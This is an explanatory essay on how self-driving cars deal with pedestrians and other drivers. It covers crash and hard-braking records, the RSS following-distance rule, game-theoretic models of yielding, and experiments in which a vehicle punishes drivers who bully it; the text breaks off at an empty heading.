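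Making a car's behavior more predictable can help only those drivers who are watching the road. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of these the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, which is about as predictable as a car can be. Thirteen drivers ran into a moving Waymo, and six hit one that was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle.

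### Braking that nobody expects

A fleet with a low collision rate could still cause some crashes by braking unexpectedly. Jang's method assumes that a car gets hit from behind in proportion to how much it drives. If driverless cars get hit more because they brake abruptly, the method overstates how well they avoid hitting others. Jang looked for this bias by checking how often the car in front was stationary at impact, and saw no sign of it. The figure was 52 percent for driverless cars and 65 percent for human-driven ones. But a car that gets hit while braking is still moving, so these figures can't rule out abrupt braking.

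The regulator's investigations give more direct evidence. NHTSA (2024) collected 7,632 cases of hard braking by Cruise's cars, without judging whether the braking was appropriate. It concluded that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, and caused an injury. Cruise recalled its software in August 2024. According to the recall, a car might brake unexpectedly if it mispredicted the path of a vehicle following closely, if that vehicle was so near that the sensors lost precision, or if the software reacted wrongly to something ahead.

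The robotaxi company Zoox had a similar recall in March 2025. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) links its cars' hard braking to four collisions, three of them with injuries, and quotes the company's admission that its software "may have reacted over-cautiously". According to the recall notice (NHTSA, 2025), the triggers were a motorcyclist rapidly approaching from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. In the motorcyclist's case, the cautious reaction makes a rear-end collision more likely.

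People inside the cars get hurt too. In 2026 TechCrunch obtained the American workplace safety agency's injury records for test drivers, who sit behind the wheel of cars under development. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* adds that a contractor employing Waymo's test drivers reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason.

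Waymo replied that safety is its main priority. Zoox said that the injuries were few for the millions of miles its test cars had driven, and that hard braking is sometimes necessary. Zoox has a point, because one of the worst injuries happened when a Waymo braked for children in its path, and the driver then took 175 days off work. The records also don't compare these drivers with people who drive ordinary cars for a living, so they can't show that robotaxis are worse.

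A maker can reduce unexpected braking by improving the car's perception or by making it brake less, but the second option can kill people. In *How humans and animals might ruin the autonomous vehicle utopia* (2019), Jason Thompson and Gemma Read mention reports that Uber had switched off safety functions that caused "erratic vehicle behavior" in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. This may have made the ride smoother, but only by making the car less cautious.

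### A published rule for safe driving

A car can be cautious without braking for everything if its maker decides in advance which dangers it has to guard against. The best-known attempt to specify those dangers is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They observe that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on all sides can't escape if a neighboring car swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* a crash and that makes up for reasonable mistakes by others, which is a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They also wanted to avoid a car so defensive that it confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

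The simplest part of RSS is the minimum distance behind another car going the same way. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula, here with slightly simpler symbols:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind and v_f that of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The car behind may be accelerating at a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at only b_min. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before braking, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

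Suppose both cars are doing 50 kilometers an hour, or 13.89 meters per second. For b_min, take 5 meters per second squared, the level above which a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping counts braking as an emergency maneuver. For b_max, take 10, the most that German rules assume for a vehicle in front. Both values appear in slides from IEEE (2022), an engineering association that publishes technical standards. With a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 2 meters per second squared, which are made-up values, the distance is

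6.94 + 0.25 + 22.17 − 9.65 ≈ 19.7 meters.

If the car behind commits to braking at 7 meters per second squared instead of 5, the required following distance drops to 13.4 meters. If it takes 1.5 seconds to react, the distance grows to 42 meters. Two makers could publish the same formula and have cars that drive very differently, and a car that reacts quickly can follow closely without breaking the rule. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a car that has reached a safe situation may accelerate freely.

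When the distance is too short, the car must make what RSS calls a proper response, which here means braking until the distance is safe again. After a collision, the blame goes to whoever failed to respond properly. This rule doesn't prevent people from cutting in. The median gap in front of Waymos that Alhuraish and colleagues measured, 7.58 meters, would be far too short at 50 kilometers an hour under the numbers above, so the robotaxi would have to fall back and the other driver would keep the place. RSS adds a way to show that the driver who cut in created the danger.

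RSS treats right of way as something that others give and nobody may take. A car with priority over a side road doesn't have to slow down merely because a driver approaching the stop sign might ignore it, as long as that driver still has room to stop. If the driver comes through anyway, the car must brake if it can, even though it has priority. The same principle would let a car drive past a pedestrian who leans forward at the curb mid-block, where the car has priority, but would still make it stop for one who steps out. In this game of Chicken, people could no longer make the car yield by threatening to go. They would have to go and risk having misjudged its braking distance. That makes bullying the car less attractive, although a pedestrian who is willing to step out early enough can still do it.

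Because Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical rule, outsiders can check it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal proofs about cars traveling in the same direction and cars meeting head-on, where both share responsibility for avoiding a collision. Such proofs hold only if the inputs are right, so a car that fails to see a cyclist can obey RSS and still hit them.

### What a car may assume about other people

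The example of the leaning pedestrian depends on what the car expects pedestrians to do next. IEEE standard 2846, published in April 2022, sets out a minimum list of assumptions that developers must consider about other road users in common driving situations, such as how fast a pedestrian may move or how hard a car ahead may brake. The assumptions must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behavior, meaning behavior that is technically possible and likely enough to have a credible or measurable rate. According to the slides, the purpose is to help the car drive safely without constraining it needlessly.

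How firmly a car can drive depends heavily on how fast it is programmed to assume pedestrians move. A car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour takes 1.44 seconds to reach a pedestrian's likely crossing point 20 meters away. The slides list one study in which jaywalkers averaged 1.8 meters per second, and at that speed a pedestrian covers 2.6 meters in the time. They also list a top running speed of 12.4 meters per second, about Usain Bolt's top speed, which would cover nearly 18 meters. A car programmed to assume walking speed can ignore everyone more than about three meters from its path, but one programmed to assume a world-class sprint would have to react to almost everybody on the sidewalk.

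The standard names the quantities and leaves developers to choose the values. IEEE published further guidance on choosing them in 2024. IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active, with an amendment from 2025. IEEE's working group says that errors in perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope, and that following it doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. But a car that follows the standard can state its assumptions openly and still be firm, if those assumptions describe how people normally behave instead of the worst they could physically do.

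### Signals, trust and checking

Pedestrians can't read a formula while they're crossing, so some designers have tried communicating with them directly through lights, symbols or text on the outside of the car. These displays can create a risk of their own. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, a familiar display made people more willing to cross even in front of cars that weren't yielding.

It is reasonable to rely on a signal that is nearly always right, which makes the problem hard. Suppose a pedestrian can check whether the car is really slowing in one second, and the check never fails. If a collision counts as a loss of a million seconds, checking is worthwhile unless the display is wrong less than once in a million crossings. People probably stop checking long before a display is that reliable. Lee's participants learned not to trust the display alone, but they saw misleading signals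 often enough to do so. On a real street the errors would be rare, and a pedestrian might get no warning before one that leads to a collision.

Braking is a more reliable signal than a display, because a car can't brake without slowing down. A display could still help when braking is hard to see, such as at night or when the car is already moving slowly. It would be safer if the display came on only after the car had begun to brake, so that it showed an action already under way rather than a planned one.

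There is less evidence on whether people trust a cautious car more than an assertive one. The mixed reactions in the merging experiment suggest that assertive driving can make some drivers, but not all, less accepting of the car. Braking for no visible reason probably reduces trust as well, since a passenger can't tell a false alarm from a real danger that the car noticed first. Rare, severe crashes may matter more than either. Teoh and colleagues point out that two crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programs involved, even though they may not have been representative of how such cars drive.

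### What people would lose if cars became harder to read

Other road users plan around a car based on what they expect it to do, and robotaxis already break some of these expectations. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found hundreds of incidents, including one in which Waymos froze together during a power outage in San Francisco. Officials in Austin said Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting. An ambulance driver knows roughly how a human driver will react to a siren, and can work around even a bad reaction. Experts told CNN that the biggest challenge may be that robotaxis succeed and fail in ways that look fundamentally different from human driving. Making the cars deliberately less readable would add to this challenge.

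Regulators would find the cars harder to test if their behavior were less predictable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that mileage alone is weak evidence of safety. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours. A car with the same rate would have about a 37 percent chance of getting through a million hours without one, so a clean record of that length proves little. The paper estimates that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its car is a thousand times safer than human drivers. Waymo's 271 million miles are less than one percent of this, and in principle the count starts again whenever the software changes. By contrast, an inspector can test a stated rule in an afternoon, for example by checking whether the car keeps its 19.7-meter distance. Companies could tune their cars to pass a known test, which is a reason to vary the test rather than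 the cars' behavior.

Anyone hurt by a car would also have a harder time proving what went wrong. A lawyer can compare a published following distance with the distance the car recorded before the crash. Without one, the injured person depends largely on the company's own account. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out part of nearly every crash description they read, and in some cases all of it. Understanding AI reports that Tesla withholds its descriptions of what happened. Even a complete account can mislead. Jang tested how well a language model could work out from the companies' descriptions which car had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other car, and the model got this right in 7 of them.

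## Yielding at random

A car that always stops for people who step out gives them no reason to wait, and nobody should build a car that never stops. A maker could instead build a car that stops nearly every time but has a small, fixed chance of driving on.

Charles Fox, a roboticist at the University of Lincoln, argues that driverless cars need a chance of this kind to make any progress among people. His argument is based on Sequential Chicken, a game that Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues (2018) described in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road*.

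### The game, box by box

In Sequential Chicken, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point along two lines at right angles. The model divides each line into boxes and time into turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously choose SLOW, which moves them one box, or FAST, which moves them two. They can't swerve, signal or stop. They crash if both are in the last two boxes, numbered 0 and 1, at the same time. Otherwise each loses only the time it took to get through.

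What a position is worth depends on the positions that can follow it. If the car is y boxes from the meeting point and the pedestrian is x boxes away, then

v(y, x) = value of the game [ v(y−1, x−1), v(y−1, x−2) ; v(y−2, x−1), v(y−2, x−2) ]

The first pair lists the outcomes if the car goes SLOW, and the second pair lists the outcomes if it goes FAST. Within each pair, the outcome if the pedestrian goes SLOW comes first. "Value" here means the payoff each side can expect if both play an equilibrium of that small game. Since neither side can stand still, the chain of games must end, so it can be solved backward from the crash.

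Suppose a turn lasts two seconds, so that a player who goes SLOW once falls one box, or one second, behind. Suppose also that a crash counts as a loss of 3 seconds for each side, on top of any time already lost. That is far too little for a real collision, but it keeps the arithmetic simple and matches the value found in an experiment described below.

If both players are two boxes away, every move takes both into the crash area, so each loses 3 seconds whatever they do. If both are three boxes away, they face the following game, with the car's loss in seconds first and the pedestrian's second:

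| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Car SLOW** | 4, 4 | 1, 0 |
| **Car FAST** | 0, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both go FAST, they crash at once. If both go SLOW, they lose a second and then crash from two boxes away. They avoid a crash only if one goes FAST and the other goes SLOW. Let p be the probability that the other player yields by going SLOW. A player who goes FAST loses 3(1 − p) seconds on average, and a player who goes SLOW loses (1 − p) + 4p. These are equal when p = 1/3, so in the mixed equilibrium each player yields one time in three and loses 2 seconds on average.

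From four boxes away, if both players go FAST, disaster is certain and each loses 3. If both go SLOW, each loses one second and then an expected 2 in the three-box game, for a total of 3. If only one yields, a single SLOW turn isn't enough to stay clear of the other player, so the yielder has to go SLOW twice and loses 2, while the other loses nothing. If each player yields with probability p, FAST and SLOW have the same expected loss when 3(1 − p) = 2(1 − p) + 3p, which gives p = 1/4 and an expected loss of 2.25 seconds. From five boxes away, the same method gives 2(1 − p) = (1 − p) + 3.25p, so each player yields about 24 percent of the time.

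The chance of yielding rises as the two players get closer, from 24 to 25 to 33 percent. Farther out it keeps falling, though not smoothly because the boxes are coarse, and at ten boxes it is below 1 percent. If the penalty for a crash is 100 seconds instead of 3, the players start giving way much earlier. Each then yields 45 percent of the time at ten boxes and just under half the time at three. Once only one player has yielded, the tie is broken and the player in front is certain to go first.

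The players crash if neither yields or if both keep yielding on the same turns. With a 3-second crash, that happens in about 36 percent of the meetings that start with a tie at five boxes. With a 100-second crash and a tie at ten boxes, it happens in about 2 percent. With a million-second crash and players who start far enough apart, each expects to lose only a second or two. Since this figure includes the crash risk, the chance of a collision can't be more than about two in a million. Fox and colleagues stress that it is never zero. If road users can signal only through their positions, the best behavior for both includes some probability of letting a collision happen.

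### Where the "must" comes from

The game itself does not support the claim that a threat *must* remain. Like ordinary Chicken, Sequential Chicken also has equilibria in which one side always goes, the other always gives way, and nobody crashes. Fox and colleagues set these aside because they want one answer that two identical strangers would both reach without communicating. *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, by Camara, Cosar and colleagues, describes how the method finds that answer. It removes the lopsided equilibria where it can, starts from an equal mixture of those that remain, and lets the players adjust to each other repeatedly until they settle on a single equilibrium.

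Two identical strangers with no rules may well have to gamble on who goes first. On real streets, traffic law settles this without anyone risking a crash, for example by giving pedestrians priority at marked crossings and cars priority elsewhere. The threat of a crash then matters only for people who break the rule.

The tie also arises partly because the model divides space into boxes. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, point out that if the boxes were very small and both sides knew each other's position and speed exactly, one would always be slightly nearer and would go first. They argue that real people and machines can't measure that precisely, which is a fair defense of the model. But better sensors or an earlier, clearer signal would then remove some of the ties that random yielding is supposed to settle.

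Soni and Fox write that when players are unequal, the stronger one, such as a car, becomes less likely to yield to the weaker one. The mixed equilibrium of the simple Chicken table gave the opposite result, since a pedestrian with more to lose made the car go less often. Both can be right, because unequal players have no symmetric equilibrium, and the answer then probably depends on the rule for choosing among the other equilibria. A maker would have to pick such a rule before programming a rational chance of not yielding, and the choice could reverse who gives way.

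### One in 200,000

A maker can work out how large a threat would have to be without the full model. Suppose a car drives on when people stay on the curb and stops for those who step out, except in a small share of cases, q. If a pedestrian loses 5 seconds by waiting and considers a crash as bad as losing 1,000,000 seconds, stepping out means an average loss of 1,000,000 × q seconds. Stepping out is therefore the worse choice when q is above 5/1,000,000, or 1 in 200,000.

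If everyone knew this and reasoned this way, nobody would push in, so nobody would get hurt. If a million people pushed in anyway, the cars would hit about five of them.

Some people would push in anyway. Somebody about to miss a train might count the delay as 300 seconds instead of 5, and deterring that person would take a threat 60 times as large, about 1 in 3,300. Others would be small children, drunk people, visitors from a city without such cars, or people who were wrong about which car was driving itself. The threat can't deter these people, and they are the ones the cars would hit.

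People can't learn about so rare an event from experience either. A person who stepped out in front of these cars ten times a day for fifty years would do it 182,500 times and still have a 40 percent chance of never meeting one that drove on. All those safe crossings would suggest that the cars always stop. News of collisions would spread, but the reports would read the same whether the car had randomly chosen not to stop or its camera had failed. The threat therefore works only if the maker announces it or people already believe in it, as they do with human drivers.

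An announcement would also have to be believable. Once somebody has stepped out, the company gains nothing by hitting them, so it has to commit the car in advance to acting against the company's interest. It can do that in software, but it can also change the software, and after the first injury a regulator would almost certainly make it do so. Cruise's robotaxi program didn't survive one crash, even though nobody had programmed the car to cause that harm. Pedestrians might reasonably conclude that no company would keep such a rule for long.

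An inspector also could not check the rule by testing the car. If the car has a 1-in-200,000 chance of driving on each time someone pushes in, the inspector would have to stage about 600,000 push-ins to be 95 percent sure of seeing it drive on at least once. The regulator would have to read the code instead, and investigators would need a record of every random draw to tell a deliberate collision from a malfunction.

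### Tests with cards, floor tiles and headsets

The threshold depends on how much people mind a crash compared with a delay, which Fox's group has tried to measure. In the first attempt, *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018), 16 people played Sequential Chicken in pairs as a board game. Each player secretly chose a card marked 1 or 2, then both revealed their cards and moved. After three ordinary games, they played three for chocolate, with two pieces for whoever crossed first, one for the other player, and none for either if they crashed. They crashed more often when chocolate was at stake. The best fit to their choices gave a crash almost no penalty.

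Camara, Cosar and colleagues then moved the game onto a floor marked with 40-centimeter squares, where 18 staff and students walked toward each other in turns of about two seconds. Only about 11 percent of their moves were not optimal under the model. But the model fit their moves only if the players considered a crash as bad as losing two thirds of a turn, a little over a second. The researchers suggested that people felt safe in the laboratory, treated the game as a race, and didn't mind bumping into another volunteer.

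Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, review these tests and a later series in which people crossed in front of a simulated car in virtual reality. The fit to the later data gave the opposite result. People would accept an almost unlimited delay to avoid a crash, and they preferred a car that decided quickly. They couldn't be hurt in virtual reality either, so the safety of the laboratory can't fully explain the earlier result. It probably mattered that they were facing something that looked like a car instead of another volunteer playing the same game.

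### A real vehicle at walking pace, or slower

Soni and Fox ran the first test with a physical self-driving vehicle. They used the OpenPodcar2, a small one-person vehicle with a top speed of 0.2 meters per second, about a seventh of normal walking speed. Its software predicted where its path and the pedestrian's would cross. If one of them would clear that spot well before the other arrived, the vehicle drove on. Otherwise it played Sequential Chicken, drawing a new move from its mixed strategy every half second, either FAST (full speed) or SLOW (half speed). It never steered around anyone.

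Standard robot software treats a person as an obstacle and stops or plans a way around them. That would have ended the game, so the researchers removed pedestrians from the vehicle's map of obstacles. To protect the participants, a passenger had to hold down a handle for the vehicle to move, and letting go cut the power to the motors.

Each of the 27 participants made 20 crossings. To slow them in proportion to the vehicle, the researchers had them put one foot on each half-meter floor tile, which made them walk about 3.5 times slower than usual. Printed instructions said that the vehicle would change its speed, as a human driver would, either to let them pass or to try to pass first. If the passenger had to intervene, the participant counted as "dead" and the crossing as a failure. The researchers fixed the number of crossings rather than the time so that participants would benefit from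 finishing quickly.

They recorded 5,773 moments, of which 572 were conflict states, where the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to collide and one had to yield. The pedestrian slowed down immediately in about a quarter of these. Pedestrians eventually won 57 percent of the conflict states and the vehicle 43 percent. That split is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the passenger changed the vehicle's starting point after each crossing, moving it closer after a pedestrian win and farther away after a loss. This produced many close contests, but it also pushed the result toward an even split.

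The evidence on how people yielded is more informative. When the vehicle hadn't yielded, almost no pedestrians had given way at 4 meters from the meeting point, but nearly all had by the time they reached it. The model reproduces this S-shaped curve well. It fits worse in the last meter because it predicts that about half of those who hadn't yet yielded will do so at each step, when in fact almost everyone did. Few people got that close, so the error has little effect on the overall curve.

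To get this fit, Soni and Fox had to treat a crash as no worse than a 3-second delay. Taken literally, this would mean that people would rather be hit than wait four seconds, so even a certain collision couldn't deter them from saving that time. The researchers think that people on a real road would treat a crash as equal to a delay of millions of seconds. The number is low because a bump at 0.2 meters per second hurts very little, the passenger was there to prevent even that, and a "crash" in the model only means that both were in the same stretch of boxes, which includes near misses. A maker therefore can't use this number to set the threat for a car in traffic.

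The passenger made an emergency stop three times in 540 crossings. The participants in those cases all said that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and wouldn't have behaved so aggressively without this safety feature. The rate is not far from that in France and Greece, where people tested the shuttles in about one in a hundred crossings. These cases also illustrate, on a small scale, the problem that the vehicle was meant to solve. The vehicle itself might not give way, but the person holding the handle always would, and some people exploited that.

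The experiment shows that people's yielding can follow the model's predicted curve when a vehicle behaves according to the model. Soni and Fox had no comparison group facing a vehicle that always gave way, so they can't say how much the threat itself made people wait. The participants were also volunteers who had been told beforehand that the vehicle might try to go first, and a real fleet would have to make that kind of announcement to a whole city.

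### Gambling with injury

Even if a threat worked, people could object that a machine must not risk injuring people. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Britain, asked the public whether an automated vehicle might ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that a person who didn't move faced some chance of injury. Their summary of the consultation cites the argument that a car that posed no credible threat could make no progress. It also gives an example of when edging forward would be unacceptable, in which people are standing around someone who lies injured in the road.

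According to the Scottish Law Commission's published analysis, 125 respondents engaged with the question. About 60 were strongly against, and one called it a "crazy question". About 30 argued in favor, most of them only for particular circumstances or with safeguards. Several opponents worried about people who couldn't get out of the way or wouldn't notice the car, such as wheelchair users and people who are deaf or blind. Fox, who gave the strongest support, compared the threat to nuclear deterrence, where carrying it out would be extremely rare but the possibility has to be real. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, thought it reasonable for people to expect some risk if they step in front of an automated vehicle when they shouldn't, as they do with other vehicles now.

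The comparison with present-day traffic is the best argument for the threat, but pedestrians fear human drivers because drivers make mistakes. A driver who saw someone in the road, could have stopped, and drove on to discourage others would be committing a serious crime. Camara and Fox concede that the law might treat a programmed collision the same way, as premeditated harm by the programmers, and that a death could be murder rather than manslaughter. They add that engineers have almost no precedent for a civilian system that deliberately hurts members of the public, even to help more people.

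Judged by total injuries, a car that drives on once in 200,000 push-ins might still be much safer than a human driver, but a car that always stops would be safer still, as the simulation by Michieli and Badia suggested. So the threat of driving on can't be justified as a safety measure. It saves the car time by putting pedestrians at risk. The case for it is better where always yielding would bring a vehicle to a complete standstill, such as a bus that can't leave its stop because people keep crossing in front of it, though a traffic light can help there.

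### Discomfort in place of collision

Fox and his colleagues have mostly moved away from using collisions as the penalty for pushy pedestrians. Camara and Fox explain that the equations require a penalty, but one smaller than a crash also works if it comes more often. They chose to study driving close enough to a pedestrian to make them uncomfortable. They build on the anthropologist Edward Hall's work on personal space, which found that people feel differently about someone within 45 centimeters, 1.2 meters and 3.6 meters.

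The 1-in-200,000 calculation can be repeated for discomfort. If a close approach feels as bad as losing 20 seconds, the car has to closely approach one in four of the people who step out to offset the five-second wait they avoid, since 20 × 1/4 = 5. If it feels only as bad as losing 3 seconds, which is one way to read the result from Soni and Fox, close approaches can't offset a five-second wait even if the car makes one every time. They could deter people only where stepping out saves less than three seconds. The scheme depends on which figure is closer to the truth on a street, and nobody knows that yet.

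Camara and Fox also divide the space in front of a pedestrian into three zones to work out where a car can come close and still avoid a collision. In the outer zone, the pedestrian can get clear without the car's help. In the innermost zone, nobody can prevent the collision. The "trust zone" lies between them. There, the pedestrian can no longer get out of the way but the car can still brake in time, so the pedestrian has to trust the car.

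A car two meters wide that brakes at 7 meters per second squared after a half-second reaction needs about 5 meters to stop from 20 kilometers an hour. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second needs 1.4 seconds to cross its path, and in that time the car travels about 8 meters. The trust zone therefore runs from 5 to 8 meters, and a car that enters it and then brakes will probably frighten the person without touching them. At 50 kilometers an hour, the car needs 21 meters to stop and travels 20 meters while the person crosses, so there is no trust zone. The car can frighten people while still able to stop only at low speed, and even then every meter it uses to do so reduces its margin for a wet road or a late detection.

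People may also get used to close approaches. *Dear Reader*, Paul Hansen's editorial on Millard-Ball's argument, mentions a developer's proposal to scare off offending pedestrians by lurching toward them "safely". Hansen expects this to work only the first few times, until people learn that the threat is idle. Whether he is right depends on what makes a close approach unpleasant. Fear of being hit should fade as people learn that the car always stops, but a reflex, like the unease of having a stranger stand too close, might last. An experiment could distinguish the two by checking whether people yield less on their twentieth crossing than on their first, but Soni and Fox pooled all 20 crossings.

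A close approach avoids hitting people but has the same targeting problem as the collision threat. A blind person may not notice it, and a frail person may fall. It also makes the car less legible, because a car that is going to stop must briefly look as though it won't.

### Chance without injury

Random behavior is uncontroversial in security work. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program developed by Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, to decide when and where to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs. The police couldn't cover every place, and anyone planning an attack could watch for a pattern, so ARMOR draws the schedule at random, giving more weight to more important places.

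A made-up case shows how to choose the probabilities. One patrol has to guard two terminals. An attack is worth 3 to the attacker at terminal A and 1 at terminal B, and nothing if the patrol is there. If the patrol always guards A, the attacker goes to B and gets 1. If it guards A with probability a and B the rest of the time, the attacker can expect 3(1 − a) at A and a at B. These are equal when a is three quarters, and the attacker then expects only 0.75 at either terminal, even if they know the probabilities.

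When airport police choose whom to check at random, an unlucky innocent traveler loses a few minutes, whereas a car that yielded at random would leave to chance who gets hurt. The police also have no reason to ignore a draw that sends them to a particular terminal, since they want to patrol somewhere anyway. The maker of a car that draws "drive on" would immediately want to override the result.

A car could use chance as the airport does if the draw only decided who waits. When a pedestrian hesitates on the curb, for example, the car could go first one time in twenty and always brake for anyone who steps into the road. Nobody would be in danger, and the car would win back a little time from people who hesitate. But the people who exploit the car step out without hesitating, and they would lose nothing.

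## Penalties for those who push in

A car that brakes for everyone who steps out could still discourage stepping out by penalizing people afterwards. The car would cooperate by default and never endanger anyone, but it would later delay the person by more time than they had gained. This penalty does not depend on randomness or secrecy, and it works better the more people know about it, so the car can stay fully predictable.

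### Paying in the next round

The Chicken table describes a single meeting. In a repeated game, the same players meet many times, and each can base today's choice on what the other did last time. The folk theorem in game theory shows that the threat of punishment in later rounds can hold players to behavior that benefits both, even if each would be tempted to cheat in a single round. This works only if the players expect enough future rounds for the threat to matter.

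The best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It became famous around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of a repeated game and tit-for-tat, one of the simplest entries, won. Other players can easily work it out. It retaliates once for each offense and then goes back to cooperating.

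A car can't bully people by forcing its way in front of them, because it would sooner or later hit someone. Punishing people by holding them up also has a drawback, since the car usually has to wait too. Its maker therefore has to find a punishment that is safe, unpleasant enough to deter people, and disadvantages the car as little as possible.

### A cap on the other side's payoff

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, turned this into a calculation. They named it after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm commits itself first and the others respond. The car chooses its strategy π_A as follows:

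maximize V_A(π_A, M(π_A)) subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

Here M(π_A) is the human's best reply to the car's strategy, V_A and V_B are the payoffs of the car and the human, and θ is the cap on the human's payoff. The car maximizes its own payoff while ensuring that even a human who replies perfectly gets no more than θ. Without the cap, the formula gives the strategy with the highest payoff for the car among those it could commit to. The harshest punishment would instead minimize the human's payoff, regardless of the car's own payoff.

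Cooper and colleagues applied the formula to a one-lane bridge that two cars reach from opposite ends. The closer car has the right of way. The cars take turns moving forward, moving back or staying put. Each side earns 13 cents minus one cent for every step it takes to get across.

To solve the game, a program lists every sequence of moves up to ten turns each, which gives a tree of about 2.6 million positions, and works backward from the ends. For each position it records the best payoff the car can get for each payoff the human might get. Where the car moves, it can choose any branch or pick between branches at random. Where the human moves, the program assumes that the car will make the other branches as unattractive as it can. At the starting position, the program picks the best point for the car that respects the cap. The paper reports three kinds of behavior:

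| Cap on the human's payoff | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 12 cents or more | Yields the bridge |
| 10 to 12 cents | Goes first, as fast as it can, even without the right of way |
| Below 10 cents | Goes first and blocks the bridge by crossing slowly |

The "yields" row doesn't follow from the formula. Loosening a cap can't lead a car to choose a lower payoff for itself, and Cooper and colleagues say that with no cap the car's best strategy is always to go first. Yielding makes sense only if the car must give the human 12 cents, rather than at most 12. This doesn't affect the experiment, which used a cap of 2 cents, but it means a car maximizing its own payoff has no reason to be polite, so the researchers had to program politeness separately.

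With the cap at 2 cents, the car blocks the bridge for nine steps (18 seconds) and then finishes crossing. The harshest punishment would be to block it forever.

### Twenty crossings for pay

The researchers recruited Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant drove a car on screen with the arrow keys for 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to cross the bridge. The participant started closer to the bridge in half the rounds, and the self-driving car started closer in the other half.

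The car followed the right-of-way rules with the 18 people in the control group, but always backed off the bridge to avoid a collision. It did the same with the 37 people in the experimental group until a participant bullied it, either by forcing it back off the bridge and finishing first when the car had the right of way, or by blocking it until time ran out. The car blocked the bridge for 18 seconds in the next round. If the participant followed the rules in a round, the car cooperated in the following one.

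Bullying was a bad bargain in the simplified game. The human earned 12 cents for going first and 10 for going second, so bullying gained 2 cents more than yielding, but the human earned only 2 cents in the punished round that followed. Someone who alternated between bullying and being punished would average 7 cents a round, against 11 for someone who took turns fairly.

About 15 percent of the participants never bullied the car. In the control group, all 16 participants who bullied it did so again. In the experimental group, 14 of the 31 who bullied it stopped after one time, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0016). The other 17 bullied the car again after it had punished them, although most of the group stopped within a few rounds. The deterrent therefore worked on many people only after the car had used it more than once, and each use also delayed the car.

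In the control group, only 32 percent of participants called their own driving fair, while 91 percent called the car's driving fair. One said they took advantage of the other car because it was "completely submissive". In the experimental group, 73 percent called their own driving fair and 85 percent called the car's driving fair, although it had made most of them wait. They evidently didn't consider the punishment unfair, which is encouraging for a company worried about its reputation.

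### The horn

The car in the experimental group also honked while a participant was bullying it and throughout the round in which it took revenge. Cooper and colleagues say that without the horn, people didn't understand why the car was behaving as it did. They offer this as an anecdote, but it makes sense, because a driver stuck behind a slow car on a bridge would otherwise probably assume that it was faulty and learn nothing from the punishment.

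The horn also makes the result harder to interpret. People might have stopped bullying the car because the honking embarrassed or annoyed them, and the honking started in the round in which they first bullied it, before they had lost any money. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the horn from that of the blocking, but they think the blocking mattered more because participants' comments were mostly about it. One wrote that the earlier gain disappeared when "the car went agonizingly slow". A third group that faced only the blocking and a fourth that faced only the horn would have separated the two effects.

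If the horn accounted for much of the deterrent effect, a manufacturer could drop the blocking and penalize people immediately without inconveniencing the passenger. But a honk can be a warning, a rebuke or a greeting, and everyone on the street hears it. In August 2024, Waymos kept people in San Francisco awake by honking at one another in a parking lot, because the company had programmed them to honk when another car backed toward them. California also allows drivers to use the horn only where safety requires a warning, so honking at someone who has already cut in would break the law.

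### From the bridge to the street

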